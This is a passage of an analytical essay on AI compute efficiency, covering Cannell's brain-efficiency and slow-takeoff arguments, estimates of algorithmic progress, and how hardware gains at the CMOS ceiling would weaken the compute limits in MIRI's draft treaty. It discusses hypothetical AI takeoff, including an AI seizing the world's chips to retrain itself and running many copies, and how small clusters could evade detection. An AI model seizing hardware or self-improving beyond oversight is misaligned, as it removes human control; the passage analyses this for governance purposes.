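Cannell thinks current algorithms are already close to the best available. Evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in several separate lineages, and AI researchers then rediscovered the same general solution, so he considers a vastly more efficient design unlikely. But this convergence mainly shows that neural networks are easy for a search to find, and it leaves open how few operations a network needs. Two networks of the same general type can differ greatly in size and ability.

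Recent progress offers some evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have made training less than ten times as efficient. He tests his account on nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about 1/600 of the training cost. Byrnes suggests that this gain could consist of:

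- a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware
- a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms
- a factor of 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware
- a factor of 8 from better data.

These are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. If they are right, much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data.

For a small device, the computation needed to run a model matters more than the cost of training it. Byrnes accepts an estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, falls about threefold a year. If the number of operations fell that fast, a task that needs 10^15 operations per second would need 10^13 after a little over four years. Chips whose energy efficiency improved by 40% a year would take almost 14 years to cut the power a hundredfold.

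Byrnes attributes most of this decline to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Someone must build the large model first, and a small model can hold only so much information, so the trend cannot continue forever. Byrnes also expects a future kind of AI that would need very little computation to reach human-level ability from scratch. If he is right, even 10^13 operations per second could be far more than necessary, but no existing system demonstrates this.

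### Running a system and training it

A device that can run a system may be far too slow to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs 10^10 FLOP for each image but took 10^19 to train. Cannell estimates that training a human-level system would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which would take a device performing 10^15 operations per second between 32 and 3,200 years. Its owner would have to buy, download or steal a model trained on a much larger machine.

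This obstacle would shrink if chips approached the CMOS ceiling. At that ceiling, 10^24 4-bit operations would take 59 kilowatt-hours, about as much energy as an electric car's battery holds. A one-kilowatt machine could finish them in two and a half days, and 10^26 operations in eight months. These figures assume that the whole training run uses 4-bit arithmetic and that moving data takes no extra energy, so a real machine would need more energy.

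Such a chip is within the calculated physical limits, but nobody can yet make one. The factories that could develop one are few, expensive and easy to identify.

### From an efficient brain to a slow takeoff

Cannell's interest in the brain's efficiency comes from a dispute about how quickly AI could improve itself. In the scenario that he attributes to Yudkowsky, often called "foom" or a fast takeoff, an AI slightly smarter than people redesigns itself repeatedly and far surpasses humanity within days or hours. Cannell thinks this is possible but unlikely. His argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* runs as follows:

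1. Greater intelligence requires more computation or better use of it, so a sudden leap must come from better software, more efficient hardware or more hardware.
2. Software is already reasonably close to its floor.
3. The brain is close to the limits for conventional hardware, so an AI that matched its efficiency would have little left to gain per joule.
4. Molecular nanotechnology would not change this, because living cells are already about as efficient as practical molecular machines can be.
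5. The AI would therefore need many more chips, and making them takes months or years.

He then estimates how fast an AI could retrain itself if it seized every suitable chip. In 2023 he put the world's stock of high-end GPUs at under a million, enough for about 10^26 FLOP per day. If a human-level system took 10^26 FLOP to train and each further step took ten times as much as the one before, the first step beyond human level would take more than a week. If the human-level system took only 10^24 FLOP, the AI might manage three steps in a week.

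Those hardware figures are now out of date. A single 100-megawatt Rubin facility can perform 1.2 × 10^26 4-bit operations per day at peak. At 16 bits, about seven such facilities would match Cannell's estimate for the whole world. His method still works, but with current hardware it gives much shorter times.

The main objection in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* is that an AI does not have to be small or efficient. The commenter habryka wrote that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory", and sees algorithms and chip production as the bottleneck rather than energy.

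Cannell conceded that brute force can overcome efficiency limits to some extent and that energy is not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he expects it to constrain a superintelligence. He also calculated that a one-gigawatt power station could eventually run 100 million brain-level systems at 10 watts each. Such a population could be extremely powerful without exceeding the brain's efficiency.

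Cannell's conclusion therefore depends much more on his claims about software and factories than on thermodynamics. An efficient brain would limit how much intelligence an AI could get per watt, but the AI could still use more watts, run faster or make more copies of itself. Cannell replies that he was arguing only against an AI that improves many thousandfold within days on existing hardware. The time needed to make chips is a strong argument against that scenario, and would be even if the brain were very inefficient, but it doesn't rule out large gains from better software.

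Cannell's physics also lost support when others examined it. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports on a contest for the best technical arguments about his claims. The winners included Byrnes and Ege Erdil, one of Ho's co-authors. One calculation used a 100-metre coaxial cable that loses 0.9 watts and could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second, or about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's claimed minimum is about 10. The cable confirms that his figure is not a physical minimum, but it is far too thick for a chip, so it does not show how much chip wires could improve. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, became much more sceptical of it.

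### What happens to a limit of 16 chips

Some proposed rules depend directly on how much computing fits into a small space. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring above 10^22. It would also prohibit any cluster outside monitored facilities with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of total chip memory. One H100-equivalent is the dense 16-bit speed of a single H100.

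One reason for setting the limit at 16 H100s is training time. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

Sixteen H100s draw 11.2 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could reach at most 207 times the H100's efficiency, at which point the same computing would take 54 watts. The table applies this factor to larger clusters and gives the treaty authors' views on how hard each would be to find today.

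| H100-equivalents | Chip power, H100s | Chip power, CMOS ceiling | Difficulty of finding it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 54 W | Likely to be challenging |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 3.4 kW | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 34 kW | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 340 kW | Easy |

Inspectors now find large data centres partly by their size and electricity use. At the efficiency ceiling, 1,000 H100-equivalents would draw about as much power as an electric kettle and could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days. Reaching that ceiling would take a 207-fold gain, or 16 years of improvement at 40% a year, and recent progress at 16-bit precision has been much slower.

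The draft also defines an H100-equivalent by a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its inputs. The new Rubin chip equals about four H100s by 16-bit speed, but almost nine by its score for 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Two Rubin chips would exceed the limit by that measure.

The limit on cluster size would do little to stop anyone from running a capable model. Sixteen H100s perform 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 16 times what Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to match the brain. Their memory could hold a model with two trillion 4-bit weights. Scher and colleagues accept that once somebody has trained a system that is dangerous to run, governments would also need more invasive measures to control its use. Their plan depends on preventing anyone from training such a system.

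### Watts, chips and operations

How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on the unit used for its limit. Limits in watts become outdated fastest, because every gain in efficiency allows more computing within the same limit. If inspectors ignored any site drawing less than 11 kilowatts, they would catch a cluster of more than 16 H100s today, but would miss one equivalent to 3,300 H100s if its chips reached the CMOS efficiency ceiling. A limit on the number of chips also allows more computing as each chip gets faster.

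Limits on operations per second, or on the total operations in a training run, allow the same amount of computation when hardware improves. But they become harder to enforce, because the machines that can exceed them get smaller, give off less heat and probably cost less. Better algorithms weaken both limits by letting developers train a more capable system with the same number of operations.

Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, one H100 could do the work of the original 16 after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer computers if these eventually became dangerous.

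Regulators could lower the limits over time to compensate for better algorithms, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body tighten the limits for 30 days in urgent cases, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. But lower limits affect more people and are harder to enforce, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do instead of how much computing they use, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

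Controls on chip production would hold up better than searches for heat, because even a 54-watt machine needs advanced chips, which still have to be made in a large factory. The draft would require tracking every new AI chip from manufacture to installation. This would not help with chips already in private hands or consumer chips that became powerful enough to matter.

### The same gains in large facilities

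Better efficiency helps large facilities as much as small devices. At the CMOS ceiling, a 100-megawatt site could perform 4.7 × 10^23 four-bit operations per second, about 340 times as many as a Rubin facility. It would still have nearly two million times the computing power of an equally efficient 54-watt machine.

That advantage would help defenders in contests where the larger computer wins, such as finding and repairing software flaws before an attacker uses them. It would help less if a small system could cause great harm by itself. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They say biological weapons may be one technology that is much easier to use than to defend against.

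More efficient facilities would also leave less time to respond if a government broke an agreement and expelled the inspectors. Today's 100-megawatt Rubin facility, running at its 4-bit peak, would take about 20 hours to perform 10^26 operations, the upper end of Cannell's estimate for training a human-level system. A site with the same power supply would take three and a half minutes at the CMOS ceiling.
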